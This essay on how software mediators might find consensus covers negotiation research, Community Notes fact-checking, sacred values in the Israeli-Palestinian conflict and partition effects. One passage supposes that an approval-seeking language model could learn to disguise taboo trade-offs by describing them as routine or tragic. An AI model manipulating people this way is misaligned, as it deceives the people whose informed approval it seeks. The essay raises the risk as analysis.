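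A system shouldn't necessarily link as many issues as possible. *Expanding the pie or spoiling the cake* (Warsitzka, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) combined data from studies covering 38,063 negotiations in which joint gains were possible. Up to three issues, the number made no significant difference to joint gains, but beyond three, having more issues reduced them. In the 21,271 negotiations with data on impasses, the number of issues had no detectable effect on how often talks failed. These comparisons are across different tasks, and they provide little evidence about adding a second issue to a dispute that has no possible trades. But they suggest that people miss trades when they have too much to keep track of, so a small package of issues that the groups prioritize differently is probably better than a large one.

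### Compensation, turns and lotteries

If two groups demand 60 and 55 out of 100, compensation can satisfy both only if it comes from outside the 100. A payment from one group's share to the other only redivides the same money. A government might add the missing 15, or one group might offer something that it values less than the other does, which again links the dispute to another issue.

Compensation is more useful when the groups can't split what they're fighting over. Suppose a building site is worth 100 to one group and 70 to another, and each wants at least 50. The group that values the site more can take it and pay 50 to the other. But some people refuse any payment, especially for compromising a value they hold sacred.

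Groups can also share something indivisible, such as the chair of a council, by taking turns. If the turns are equally valuable, two groups each get half, so alternating can satisfy two demands for 50% but not demands for 60% and 55%. Going first may also be an advantage. If each turn is worth 90% of the one before and the turns go on indefinitely, the group that starts gets about 53% of the total value. The group that goes second also has to trust that it will get its turn.

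Repetition can create some of that trust. In an example from *Coalitions in Repeated Games* (2019), three players repeatedly divide a dollar, and every division needs player 1's approval. If they played only once, player 1 would take everything. In the repeated game, they can plan to split the dollar equally each round, with player 1 getting everything after any departure from the plan. If the other two care enough about later rounds, neither will accept a one-time gain to help player 1 break the plan. But if player 1 can make secret side payments to each of them, she takes the whole dollar every round.

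If groups can neither divide something nor take turns with it, a lottery can decide who gets it. Dutta and colleagues point out that the shares in a division of one unit can also represent each group's chance of winning a lottery. So if one group demands a 60% chance and another demands 55%, no lottery can satisfy both. If three groups vote on the odds, a majority can overturn any set of odds, just as it can overturn any division of money.

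Lotteries do help when a partial share is useless. If two towns each need all 100 to build a bridge, an even split leaves both without one, while a coin toss gives each a 50% chance. Both towns might prefer the toss to the default. They have to agree to it in advance and be unable to back out, because the loser may well regret agreeing.

### Disputes that only look fixed

People often assume they are dividing a fixed amount when they aren't, an error psychologists call the fixed-pie bias. *Social perception in negotiation* (Thompson and Hastie, 1990) reports two studies in which most negotiators began by expecting the other side's interests to be completely opposed to their own. Most of what they learned about possible joint gains came in the first few minutes, and those who learned early earned more than those who learned late. A substantial number never noticed that both sides wanted the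 same thing on some issues.

Bazerman describes a simulated negotiation by Thompson in which both sides preferred the same outcome on two of the eight issues. Even so, 39% of pairs failed to agree on that outcome for at least one of the two. Thompson and Hrebec (1996), in *Lose-lose agreements in interdependent decision making*, reviewed 32 experiments and concluded that agreements worse for both sides than an available alternative are pervasive.

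*They saw a negotiation* reports that neutral observers were more likely than the negotiators to spot compatible interests. This is some reason to expect a software mediator to help, though the observers were people. People's judgement of a proposal can also depend on who they think made it. Bazerman recounts a 1990 study in which Lee Ross and Connie Stillinger asked people to judge an arms reduction proposal. 56% thought it dramatically favoured the Soviet Union when the interviewer attributed it to Mikhail Gorbachev, while 27% thought it favoured the Soviet Union when the interviewer implied that it came from Ronald Reagan.

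Zero-sum thinking also affects how people judge everyday exchanges. *Psychological Underpinnings of Zero-Sum Thinking* (Johnson, Zhang and Keil, 2018) described 12 voluntary exchanges, such as buying a shirt or trading soy sauce for vinegar, and asked participants how much better or worse off each party was afterwards. Of the 86 participants analysed, 88% judged that at least one exchange produced no overall gain. That share fell to about 40% when the researchers gave a reason for each exchange, even one as simple as the buyer wanting the shirt. Judging just one of the 12 exchanges this way was enough to be counted, though, and on average participants judged only about 30% of them this way.

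These experiments show that people can mistake a dispute in which all sides could gain for one over a fixed amount. Because the researchers chose situations where joint gains were possible, the experiments don't measure how common this mistake is in politics.

In *Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of US Political Differences*, Chinoy, Nunn and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 20,400 US residents on whether gains for one country, or for one ethnic, income or citizenship group, generally come at the expense of others. People who agreed with one statement tended to agree with the rest, with correlations from 0.29 to 0.57. Democrats were more likely to see ethnicity, trade and income as zero-sum, while Republicans were more likely to see non-citizens' economic gains that way. These views aren't necessarily mistaken, since some gains do come at others' expense. But the results suggest that two groups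 may disagree about whether the amount to be divided is fixed, and a mediator would have to address that disagreement before proposing a trade.

Some groups also care about being ahead of other groups. *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (Hargreaves Heap and Seven, 2026) notes that if two parties care only about the difference between their payoffs, every game between them becomes zero-sum, because one party's lead is the other's deficit. Swapping the two pies raises both groups from 200 to 300 but leaves the difference at zero, so groups that cared only about their lead would see no gain in it.

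## Yes-or-no disputes about facts

Groups that together want more money than a budget contains can still trade, take turns or ask for compensation. These options don't help when groups disagree about whether something happened. For example, a candidate either received votes in a particular batch of ballots or didn't. Stray and colleagues' encouraging results with chatbot answers don't cover such disputes.

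A response to a yes-or-no question can affirm the claim, deny it or do neither. If one group accepts only responses that affirm it and another accepts only responses that deny it, no response can satisfy both without contradicting itself. If the groups are less strict, both may accept a response that does neither, such as "people have raised questions about the count", but that response leaves the question unanswered.

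Some apparent yes-or-no disputes about facts arise because groups interpret the same question differently. Whether crime rose last year may depend on the city and the type of crime, and each group may be right about a different city or type. Once they agree on what the question means, it has one answer.

### Compromising on a probability

A system could state a probability instead of answering yes or no. Suppose group A thinks a claim is 95% likely to be true, group B thinks it is 10% likely, and each accepts any probability within 25 percentage points of its own. A then accepts anything from 70% to 100%, and B accepts anything from 0% to 35%. Both reject 50%, along with every other figure between 35% and 70%, and any figure outside that gap satisfies only one of them. The two ranges would not meet until each group tolerated a difference of 42.5 points, and then only at 52.5%.

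Splitting a budget evenly gives each group part of what it wanted. On a yes-or-no question of fact, however, "50-50" is a third opinion, that the evidence is evenly balanced, and both groups think that opinion is wrong.

The compromise can also be far less accurate than one of the original views. A common measure of error is the squared difference between the stated probability and the truth, which counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. If the claim is false, the error is 0.90 for A, 0.01 for B and 0.28 for the compromise of 0.525, so the compromise is more accurate than A's view but has about 28 times the error of B's.

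### Why shared evidence may not produce agreement

The groups might instead change their minds. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two people must assign the same probability to a claim if three conditions hold. They must start with the same prior, meaning the same probabilities before either receives any private information. They must update those probabilities by Bayes' rule. Their current probabilities must also be common knowledge, so that each knows the other's, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end.

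The proof is short. Let *M* be the set of situations that remain possible given only what is common knowledge between them. *M* divides into smaller sets according to what the first person might have privately learned, and in each of these her probability for the claim is the same number, *q*(1), because her probability is common knowledge. Averaging over all of them gives

P(claim | *M*) = *q*(1)

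The same argument for the second person gives P(claim | *M*) = *q*(2). Both calculations use the same prior, so *q*(1) and *q*(2) must be equal.

In the example, suppose both groups start at 0.5. A then sees evidence that is 19 times as likely if the claim is true, which moves A to 0.95. B sees different evidence that is 9 times as likely if the claim is false, which moves B to 0.10. If they exchange probabilities and trust each other's reasoning, each can work out how strong the other's evidence was. If the two pieces of evidence are also independent given whether the claim is true, the combined odds are 19 × 1/9, or about 2.1 to 1, and both groups move to 0.68, which neither would have accepted before the exchange.

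Political groups rarely meet these conditions. They may not believe the other side reasons honestly. The shared prior is also a stronger assumption than it looks, because it has to include beliefs about which sources are reliable.

In 2016, the economists Daron Acemoglu, Victor Chernozhukov and Muhamet Yildiz examined whether shared evidence brings people's beliefs together. An unlimited supply of it normally does if people know how the evidence relates to the truth, but if they are even slightly unsure, and unsure in different ways, their beliefs can still end up far apart. Whether slight doubts have this effect depends on how much probability people give to extreme possibilities, such as a source being wholly unreliable. If that probability falls fast enough as the possibilities become more extreme, slight doubts cause only slight disagreement.

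Suppose two people both start at 50% on whether a vote count is correct, and three officials then independently confirm it. The first person thinks an official is nine times as likely to confirm a correct count as a wrong one, so the three confirmations raise the odds that the count is correct to 729 to 1. The second suspects that officials would hurry to defend a rigged count. She expects 90% of them to confirm a wrong count but only 60% to bother confirming a correct one. Each confirmation therefore multiplies her odds by two-thirds, and after three she puts that probability at 23%.

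Both people have followed Bayes' rule on the same evidence. A fourth official would push them further apart, so a system that responds to disagreement by adding official sources could make it worse. A source that the second person trusts would be more likely to bring them closer together.

### The Los Angeles vote count

Los Angeles held a mayoral primary on 2 June 2026. The candidates included Karen Bass, the incumbent; Nithya Raman, a city politician; and Spencer Pratt, a conservative challenger. In the following days, people posted on X that a late update had added 24,000 votes, none of them for Pratt. Many took this as evidence of fraud, since such a result would be extremely unlikely in an honest count.

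*Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* (DiResta, 2026) traces the zero to the Associated Press's automated results feed. On the night of 3 June, the feed updated the totals for one set of candidates, including Bass and Raman, sixty seconds before it updated those for another set, including Pratt, and someone took a screenshot in between. Over the two updates, Pratt gained 21,870 votes, Bass 12,850 and Raman 9,521. Poynter also attributed the claim to a lag in the feed. Bill Essayli, the Trump administration's US attorney in Los Angeles, reviewed the county's records and stated that every candidate had received votes in every update.

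DiResta then examined the public Community Notes data as of 10 June. People and AI note writers had proposed 60 notes on 29 posts that made the claim, and those posts had about 25 million views in total. X published none of the 60 notes, of which 51 corrected the claim and eight supported it.

A lack of ratings can't explain this. A dashboard at Toronto Metropolitan University, which separates notes with few ratings from notes on which raters are divided, classified nearly all of the notes in question as divided. DiResta acknowledges that a note's raters are mostly people who saw the post, so they may not be politically varied, but she thinks this is less likely to be the explanation when a post has millions of views.

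One of the failed drafts also shows how easily a system can check the wrong fact. X's Collaborative Notes tool first produced a note confirming that the results included a batch in which Pratt gained no votes. News sites had briefly displayed such a batch, but there was none in the actual count. The tool later corrected the note.

DiResta's explanation is that a faction motivated to believe a claim can in effect veto its correction, and that people who distrust every referee treat further confirmation as a sign of a larger plot. This fits the example of the three officials, but the ratings don't show raters' motives. Some raters may have objected to the wording, and others may have strategically rejected notes they knew were accurate. The sources DiResta lists from the notes are the county's results page, an independent results feed and a visualization of the county's data. Essayli's statement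 is not among them, so the case only weakly tests whether a source from the doubters' own side could have persuaded them.

### Which notes get published

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti analyzed 1.9 million notes proposed by March 2025. Of the notes that called a post misleading, X published 11.97%. Raters agreed that another 2.81% were unhelpful, and the remaining 85.22% stayed unresolved. In the United States, the share published varied greatly by topic.

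| Topic of the note | Share published |
|---|---|
| Scams, fraud and impersonation | 39.0% |
| Russia–Ukraine war | 11.7% |
| Presidential candidates and parties | 6.0% |
| Israel–Palestine conflict | 5.5% |

Groups can still agree on a yes-or-no question, such as whether an account is impersonating a bank. If both groups think a claim is about 95% likely, they accept the same range of answers, so the lack of a middle answer doesn't matter. Agreement becomes difficult when their beliefs are far apart, as they often are in politics. This affects both parties. Among posts with a proposed note, X published a note on 3% of Elon Musk's posts and on less than 0.1% of those by Kamala Harris's campaign.

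A shortage of raters is unlikely to explain the low rates for politics, because political content makes up 65.2% of the posts and attracts 76.6% of the ratings. Poor notes are a more plausible explanation, since people writing about candidates may be more inclined to offer opinions. De la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld (2025) checked this on a small scale in *The trust-consensus paradox*, written for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation. They reviewed the 25 notes on the 2024 US elections with the most votes and judged 11 to be accurate, necessary and in line with X's standards. X had published only two of the 25. So 14 notes had failings that might justify leaving them unpublished, but at least nine good notes also went unpublished.

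Citing a professional fact-checker may also make a note more likely to be published. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that X published 21.3% of US notes that cited professional fact-checkers, compared with 15.2% of US notes overall. The gap was larger for writers whom the algorithm places on the right (26.9% against 15.4%) than for those on the left (17.6% against 15.0%). Perhaps raters find a fact-check more convincing when the writer comes from the side that usually distrusts fact-checkers. But writers choose when to cite a fact-check, and they may do so for claims that are easier to settle.

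### The 2026 midterms

The US midterm elections of 3 November 2026 were a larger test. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reports a study by NewsGuard, a company that rates the credibility of news sources. NewsGuard checked whether posts on X that advanced false claims about the elections had a note. One post claimed that New York and California had made it illegal for voters to show identification. NewsGuard found no note on 93.1% of the posts. Thirteen had one, which implies a sample of about 188. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026), the posts spreading 23 of the 27 false claims had no notes.

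EconoTimes' *X Accounted for 55% of Tracked Midterm False-Claim Appearances, NewsGuard Says* (2026) points out that AFP's report in the Straits Times did not give the sample size, the dates or the method of calculation. Without knowing how NewsGuard picked the posts, readers can't tell how well they represent false election claims on X.

The 93.1% also doesn't measure disagreement, because a post may lack a note only because nobody wrote one. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that contributors had proposed notes on only 12.5% of the posts for which users had requested them. De la Fuente and colleagues looked at two sets of 50 popular posts containing false claims. In the set about the man who shot at Donald Trump in July 2024, just over 20% of posts had a published note, and only about 15% of the rest had a proposed one. In the set about two hurricanes that autumn, 10% had a published note, and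 half of the rest had a proposed one. Disagreement among raters could therefore explain at most about 15% of the missing notes in the first set and half in the second.

AI note writers may reduce the shortage of drafts, but they have trouble finding evidence. DiResta (2026), in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, reports that state and local government websites often block automated access, so the bot has to wait until a journalist or fact-checker publishes the same information. DiResta also found that an accurate, neutrally worded note might still not pass.

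The midterm figure looks worse than an earlier one. Fortune (2024) reported that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a frequent critic of X, found no accurate notes on 209 of 283 misleading posts (74%) about the 2024 US elections. The two organizations chose their posts separately, so the difference doesn't show that the program got worse.

Meta's program, which uses X's open-source algorithm, published a fair number of political notes. For *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*, Mantzarlis (2026) collected 6,519 notes that appeared on Facebook, Instagram and Threads between 4 October and 3 November. A language model classified 1,669 of them, about a quarter, as being about US politics. Mantzarlis checked 5% of the classifications by hand and agreed with 90% of those.

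Some of these notes corrected politicians, whom Meta's professional fact-checkers had not been allowed to correct. But many contained opinions or unnecessary context instead of checking a fact. People on both sides can therefore approve the same note on a political subject, though what they approve is sometimes not a factual correction. Meta doesn't release the notes that failed, so nobody outside the company can calculate a publication rate to compare with X's.

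### Whether approval is evidence of truth

Defenders of bridging argue that a correction is useful only if people believe it, and that people are more likely to believe one approved by opposing sides. De la Fuente and colleagues found that people across the political spectrum appear to trust Community Notes. The researchers also cite work in which people trusted the notes more than plain misinformation warnings, and a study in which 97% of notes on vaccine misinformation were judged accurate.

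Published notes also affect behaviour. EconoTimes describes a study in *Nature Communications* of 237,180 chains of reposts between October 2022 and June 2024. Displaying a note reduced a post's later spread by 61.2% on average. Engadget's *X's Community Notes feature has one job* reports that Keith Coleman, who runs Community Notes, cited similar findings in 2024, along with an 80% increase in the deletion of posts that received a note.

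These benefits are substantial, but they apply only to posts that get a note. The *Nature Communications* study estimated a much smaller reduction in total engagement across the system, 14.9%, and the effect on later spread was weaker for political posts. Delays also limit the benefit. De la Fuente and colleagues found that notes took a median of 15.6 hours to appear, by which time a post has usually had most of its views.

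It is also unclear how much bridging contributes to people's trust in notes. In the research that compared notes with plain warnings, people trusted the notes more mainly because of the added context. Readers might therefore trust a well-explained correction just as much if it had never passed a vote. To test this, researchers would need to show people the same text and tell only some of them that opposing sides had approved it.

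Critics object that approval measures agreement, not truth. DiResta, who supports Community Notes as one tool among several, argues that the system may only establish whether people who disagree about a claim can agree on a note. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, has called Community Notes an inadequate replacement for fact-checking. The Los Angeles case and the unpublished 2024 election notes are good evidence that raters can reject accurate corrections.

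These cases are not evidence that raters approve false notes. X also left the eight notes supporting the Los Angeles claim unpublished. Columbia Journalism Review describes another false note, which said that an MSNBC clip of a Boston protest was from 2017. That note never passed, and it misled people only because someone spread a screenshot of the draft. But bridging does little to stop errors that both sides share, because a false note that everyone believes would pass easily. De la Fuente and colleagues found dozens of references to Kremlin-linked propaganda sites in published notes, although citing such a site doesn't necessarily make a note false.

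Much of the two sides' evidence is compatible, because defenders count how many published notes are accurate and critics count how many accurate notes get published. Suppose people propose 1,000 notes, of which 700 are accurate, and the system publishes 100, of which 97 are accurate. Publication is then strong evidence that a note is accurate, since it raises the likelihood from 70% to 97%. But 603 of the 900 unpublished notes are also accurate, so learning that a note was not published lowers the likelihood only from 70% to 67%.

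Some software, including part of X's AI note writer, learns from ratings. If raters reject an accurate correction because one side disbelieves it, the software would learn to avoid that correction, just as it learns to avoid false or badly written notes. To prevent this, designers would need a separate measure of accuracy, such as a check against official records.

The older approach, in which fact-checkers compare a claim with the record, measures accuracy, but many people dismissed the results as biased. De la Fuente and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that Community Notes could face the same problem if it published more notes on divisive subjects, because trust in the program may depend on avoiding them. An experiment could show some users only the notes that both sides approve, show others well-sourced but contested notes as well, and compare the two groups' trust in the program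 after a few months. If trust was only slightly lower in the second group, there would be little reason to withhold an accurate correction from everyone because one side disbelieves it.

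## Values that people refuse to trade

Paying groups or linking disputes can settle a conflict only if each group will give up some of one thing for enough of another. Many people say they would not give up certain things at any price, such as a holy site or the right to return to a family home. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) call a value sacred if a moral community treats it as infinitely important and so rules out comparing it with ordinary goods. Their examples include faith in God, but also secular values such as racial equality and the radical libertarian's commitment to individual autonomy.

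In *Protected Values*, Baron and Spranca (1997) call much the same thing a "protected value", and propose that such values come from rules about actions, not from concern about outcomes. For example, people who hold forests as a protected value tend to say they shouldn't buy shares in a company that destroys forests, even if the purchase wouldn't change anyone else's behaviour. They also tend to say that destroying a small forest is as bad as destroying a large one.

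A taboo trade-off exchanges something sacred for something ordinary. Tetlock and colleagues argue that merely considering one is a kind of betrayal, so a parent who works out a price for a child has already failed as a parent. They predict that observers will be angrier the longer someone considers such an offer, even if the person finally refuses. A tragic trade-off is a choice between two sacred values, such as deciding which of two dying children gets the only available liver. People find these choices painful but legitimate.

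### Why no payment is enough

A lexical ordering is a simple way to represent a refusal to trade. It works like a dictionary, which sorts words by their first letter and looks at the second only to break ties. If an outcome leaves a group with an amount *s* of its sacred good and an amount *m* of money, the group prefers (*s*, *m*) to (*s*′, *m*′) if

*s* > *s*′, or *s* = *s*′ and *m* > *m*′

If someone has *s* units of an ordinary good and *m* in money, the total value might be *w* × *s* + *m*. A payment of *w* would then make up for losing one unit of the good, however large *w* is. Under a lexical ordering that puts the good above money, no payment would make up for the loss.

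Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues say that people act as if a sacred value had infinite utility, but doubt that infinite utility is coherent. One difficulty is that if losing one forest and losing ten are both infinitely bad, then losing ten is no worse than losing one. A lexical ordering avoids this because a larger *s* is always better.

Suppose groups A and B both claim a shrine that only one can own, and each holds its claim sacred. Without a settlement, both claims survive, so *s* is 1 for each group. A settlement that awards the shrine to A ends B's claim, which reduces B's *s* to 0. B then compares (0, *m*) with (1, 0) and refuses, however large *m* is. A refuses any award to B for the same reason. Every settlement ends one of the claims, so the two acceptance sets do not overlap.

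In the earlier example of a building site, one group could take the site and pay 50 to the other. With the shrine, no payment helps, even from a rich outsider. A coin toss fails too, because it lowers the expected value of *s* from 1 to one-half for both groups.

This result depends on what each group thinks it has now. If B cared only about possessing the shrine, and A already possessed it, B would have nothing sacred left to lose and would take the money. If B still refuses, it is probably protecting its claim to the shrine, or refusing to take part in giving that claim up, which fits Baron and Spranca's account. This suggests that B may accept A's possession of the shrine if the settlement openly recognizes B's claim instead of ending it.

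### Adding money or recognition to a peace deal

In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) tested how people respond to both kinds of offer by surveying 601 Jewish Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. All the participants opposed compromise on the issues in question, but only some, whom the researchers called moral absolutists, rejected it no matter how great the benefit to their people. Moral absolutists made up 46% of the settlers on giving up land, 54% of the students on both Jerusalem and the right of return, and more than 80% of the refugees on the right of return.

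The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal. The first contained only the basic compromise, the second added a material benefit, and the third added a symbolic concession by the other side. Each population judged two deals, and the table shows one deal per population.

| Participants | Basic compromise | Added benefit | Added symbolic concession |
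|---|---|---|---|
| Settlers | Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank; two states | US pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return |
| Students | Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem; two states | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for 10 years | Israel formally gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |
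| Refugees | Palestinians give up the right to return to homes in Israel; two states | US and EU pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |

Among the settlers and students who were not absolutists, the added benefit reduced anger and support for violent opposition, as an economist would expect. Among absolutists in all three populations, it increased both. This backlash also occurred in the two of the six deals where the benefit was a life of peace and prosperity rather than money. Absolutists therefore seem to object to the exchange itself, not just to being offered cash.

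Symbolic concessions made absolutists less hostile. Compared with the basic deal, they halved the odds that a student would express intense anger and disgust, and the odds that a refugee would report joy at hearing of a suicide attack. Among settlers, they cut the odds of intense support for violence by three-quarters, which would lower a rate of 30% to about 10%. The concessions didn't seem to make absolutists more confident that the deal would work, which is some evidence that they valued the gesture itself.

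Ginges and colleagues also quote leaders on both sides who put recognition before bargaining. In 2006 Ghazi Hamad, a Hamas spokesman, wanted Israel to apologize for the Palestinians' tragedy in 1948 before negotiating over the right of return. Isaac Ben Israel, a former Israeli general, said Israel could deal with Hamas once it felt Hamas had recognized its right to exist as a Jewish state.

The main limitation is that the researchers measured hostility rather than acceptance, and someone can be less angry about a deal and still vote against it. A symbolic concession to one side may also be a taboo trade-off for the other, as when Israel gives up a right to land that nearly half the settlers hold sacred.

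One pair of deals nearly tested whether both sides could tolerate the same package. The settlers judged a two-state deal in which Israel recognized the legitimacy of the right of return but admitted no refugees, while Palestinians recognized the Jewish people's right to the Land of Israel. The refugees judged a nearly identical deal. Absolutists in both populations were less hostile when the deal included the other side's recognition. This result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that majorities would have approved.

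These results also explain why the approval threshold matters so much in a sacred conflict. If 46% of a group rejects every deal that gives up land, no such deal can get more than 54% approval. The group might still accept one at a 50% threshold, but not at 60%. Among the refugees, a deal that gives up the right of return couldn't reach even 20% unless it changed some absolutists' minds.

### Later studies of the backlash

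In *What Sustains Wars*, Atran (2025) reports that he and his colleagues surveyed more than 5,000 Palestinians and Israelis between 2004 and 2013 and found that larger payments produced more disgust. In one test, shortly before Israel removed settlers from Gaza, the researchers showed the settlers the compensation the government was actually offering, and the settlers fiercely rejected it.

Some values have also become sacred only recently. Dehghani, Atran and colleagues (2010) surveyed 1,997 Iranians for *Sacred values and conflict over Iran's nuclear program* and found that a small share held nuclear energy sacred. Both rewards and punishments made these people angrier about giving it up. The researchers found no such effect for nuclear weapons. Atran describes other work in which people who felt socially excluded began to treat merely important values as sacred. If exclusion has this effect,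 a consultation that leaves a group out might make the conflict harder to settle.

In *Sacred values in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict*, Sheikh, Ginges and Atran found that Palestinians who held the central issues sacred were less open to social influence. So showing such people that most others approve of a draft is unlikely to win them over either.

Atran is an author of all these studies, including the original, so they are not independent replications.

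### Absolute values that give way

In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (2000), Baron and Leshner tested whether people mean it when they say that no benefit could justify an action. In seven experiments, mostly online with about 50 people each, they asked about actions such as clear-cutting an old-growth forest or buying clothes made by children. In the first experiment, 57% of the answers were absolute refusals. When the interviewer asked people to imagine a benefit that would justify the action, they could think of one for about half of the actions they had ruled out, but they changed only about 10% of their refusals.

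The effect was larger in another experiment, where asking people for counterexamples reduced the share of absolute refusals from 48% to 34%. The share stayed almost the same for actions that the researchers didn't challenge. Most of the counterexamples traded one thing for another of the same kind, such as destroying one species' habitat to save several other species. People were mainly admitting that they would make tragic trade-offs, which is a smaller concession than agreeing to sell something sacred.

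Risk is a harder test for the lexical model. If no benefit can make up for losing a species, no benefit can make up for a small chance of losing one, because a policy that takes the chance often enough will eventually cause the loss. Baron and Leshner asked people whether they would approve a genetically engineered wheat with various benefits and risks, including deaths and extinctions. Even when people said the wheat was acceptable only if it did no harm, they approved it 43% of the time if the benefit was certain and the chance of harm was one in ten million. Approval fell to 7.5% when the chance of harm was one in ten.

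In a further experiment, people were less willing to accept a harm as the number of occurrences rose from 1 to 125, and this was as true for protected values as for ordinary ones. The number would not matter under a strict rule against any harm. The earlier participants may have treated one in ten million as zero, but that would not explain this result. Baron and Leshner conclude that protected values are "strong opinions, weakly held".

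Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people often go along with a taboo trade-off once someone describes it as routine or tragic. Scientific American gives the example of organ sales, which people find more acceptable when described as the only way to prevent deaths. A language model could easily produce such descriptions, so a system that seeks approval might learn to disguise taboo trade-offs. People could then withdraw their approval as soon as someone described the trade-off more bluntly.

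The two bodies of evidence conflict less than they seem to. Baron and Leshner's participants were mostly students judging matters far from their own lives, such as dolphins and dams. They could change an answer without betraying anyone, but a refugee who gives up the right of return may lose standing in a community organized around that right. Baron and Leshner also asked people to find their own reasons for an exception, whereas Ginges and colleagues presented an offer from outside, often from an enemy.

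However, Ginges and colleagues identified absolutists by asking the kind of question that Baron and Leshner found unreliable, and didn't challenge the answers. Some of the 46% of settlers might have thought of an exception if asked for one. The people identified this way did react to money in the opposite way from everyone else, so the question measured a real difference, though perhaps not an unconditional refusal. Both teams' results suggest that people who reject payment may still give up one sacred thing for another.

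### The Israeli-Palestinian dialogue of 2024

Konya and colleagues ran their project with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders from April to July 2024, during the war in Gaza. They worked in partnership with the Alliance for Middle East Peace, a network of peacebuilding organizations. The researchers counted three groups separately: Israeli Jews, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and Palestinian citizens of Israel, who may not fully identify with either of the other two.

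Each group held its own dialogue before the joint one, because there was too little trust to begin together. Israeli Jews went first, since they were the more powerful side and whichever group started had to do so without reassurance from the others. About 100 people took part in the separate dialogues and about 120 in the joint one.

In the separate dialogues, participants named their red lines, meaning acts they would not commit or would not accept from the other side. Each side's top three demands of the other resembled limits that the other had already set for itself. For example, Palestinians would not accept calls for forced displacement, and Israeli Jews had ruled out talk of deporting Palestinians. Some matches were looser. Palestinians also objected to support for the war and to the view that the Israeli army is moral, while the nearest Israeli limit was against harming Palestinian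 civilians. An Israeli could observe that limit and still support the army.

Red lines like these can be compatible even though they are absolute. If one group forbids calls to destroy Israel and another forbids calls to expel Palestinians, a single statement can respect both. The shrine is different because both groups make an absolute demand for the same thing.

Israeli Jews would not accept justification of the attack of 7 October 2023, and others worried that this would rule out discussing why it happened. In a small meeting of Israeli and Palestinian facilitators and stakeholders, the two sides agreed that "justification" meant calling the attack morally right, and that explaining its causes was allowed. Nobody had to weaken a moral commitment, because the disagreement was about what "justification" meant.

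In the joint dialogue, participants wrote and voted on anonymous statements in Hebrew, Palestinian Arabic or English, with machine translation between them. Israeli and Palestinian reviewers checked the questions, the software's shortlist of these statements, and the results. The final vote used no predictions, so software errors couldn't inflate the reported support. The researchers published ten statements, five addressed to world leaders and five to residents of the region.

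| Statement | Lowest agreement in any group |
|---|---|
| **To world leaders** | |
| Immediate ceasefire and release of all hostages | 92% |
| Recognize both sides' trauma | 90% |
| International fund to lay the foundations for a comprehensive solution | 93% |
| Include civil society in peacebuilding discussions | 94% |
| Global coalition to help rebuild Gaza | 93% |
| **To residents** | |
| Condemn violence and promote human dignity | 93% |
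| Demand an end to occupation and settlement expansion | 84% |
| Press governments to end hostilities and negotiate | 92% |
| Recognize both peoples' right of self-determination | 96% |
| Regional coalition against violence and extremism | 92% |

Participants ranked a combined demand for a ceasefire and hostage release first among the five demands to leaders. It links two issues, as a negotiator might. The Alliance put all five demands into a joint letter for its work with governments.

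### How much the agreement proves

The dialogue is good evidence that groups in a conflict over sacred values can jointly approve something important. The participants demanded an immediate ceasefire in the middle of a war and an end to occupation, both of which are substantive demands. Before the project began, many people doubted that the groups could even have a constructive conversation.

But none of the ten statements settles where a border should run, who should govern Jerusalem or whether refugees may return to homes inside Israel. Even the demand to end the occupation doesn't specify which land is occupied, and the proposed fund would support a comprehensive solution that is never defined. Konya and colleagues acknowledge that people agree more easily on abstract or inoffensive statements than on specific ones, and that a search based only on approval may therefore favour statements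 too vague to be the basis of a peace agreement.

Readers can't tell whether a statement on a missing subject, such as Jerusalem, failed to win agreement or whether nobody proposed one. The joint dialogue covered other topics too, but the researchers published only statements intended for outsiders. They also withheld each group's separate results, to avoid giving anyone material for stirring up division.

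The dialogue's participants already worked for peace, whereas Ginges and colleagues deliberately surveyed populations that opposed compromise. The dialogue also had no control group, so it is unclear how much the software contributed. The same people might have agreed on the same ten statements in an ordinary meeting.

At least 96% of every group approved the statement with the most support, which recognizes both peoples' right of self-determination. It is also the most relevant to the experiments, because it resembles the symbolic concessions that made absolutists less hostile. It requires each side to acknowledge something the other holds dear, and no one has to accept a payment. A system working on a conflict over sacred values should therefore probably look for reciprocal recognition before compensation.

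A stronger test would combine the two projects. Researchers could ask random samples of Israelis and Palestinians, including settlers and supporters of Hamas, whether they would accept specific deals on land, Jerusalem and refugees, with and without mutual recognition. Konya and colleagues suggest telephone and in-person sampling for future final votes, because no nationally representative online panel exists for the West Bank and Gaza. If adding recognition raised approval of the same deal above the threshold on every side, that would be evidence that consensus is possible in such a conflict. If it only reduced anger, recognition might still make violence less likely, but the groups would have no settlement that they all accept.

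## How the choice of groups decides whether a consensus exists

In a war between Israelis and Palestinians, a system should clearly count the two sides separately. Many disputes have no obvious sides, so someone has to choose a partition, a way of dividing the population into groups. That choice can decide whether a statement counts as acceptable to every group, even if nobody changes their vote.

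Suppose 70 of 100 people approve a statement, and a group counts as accepting it if at least 60% of its members approve. A system could divide these people by region or by party.

| Partition | First group | Second group | Lowest rate | Every group accepts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By region | 35 of 50 (70%) | 35 of 50 (70%) | 70% | Yes |
| By party | 57 of 60 (95%) | 13 of 40 (32.5%) | 32.5% | No |

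Both rows are correct. The regions do agree and the parties don't, so a claim of consensus means little unless it includes the partition.

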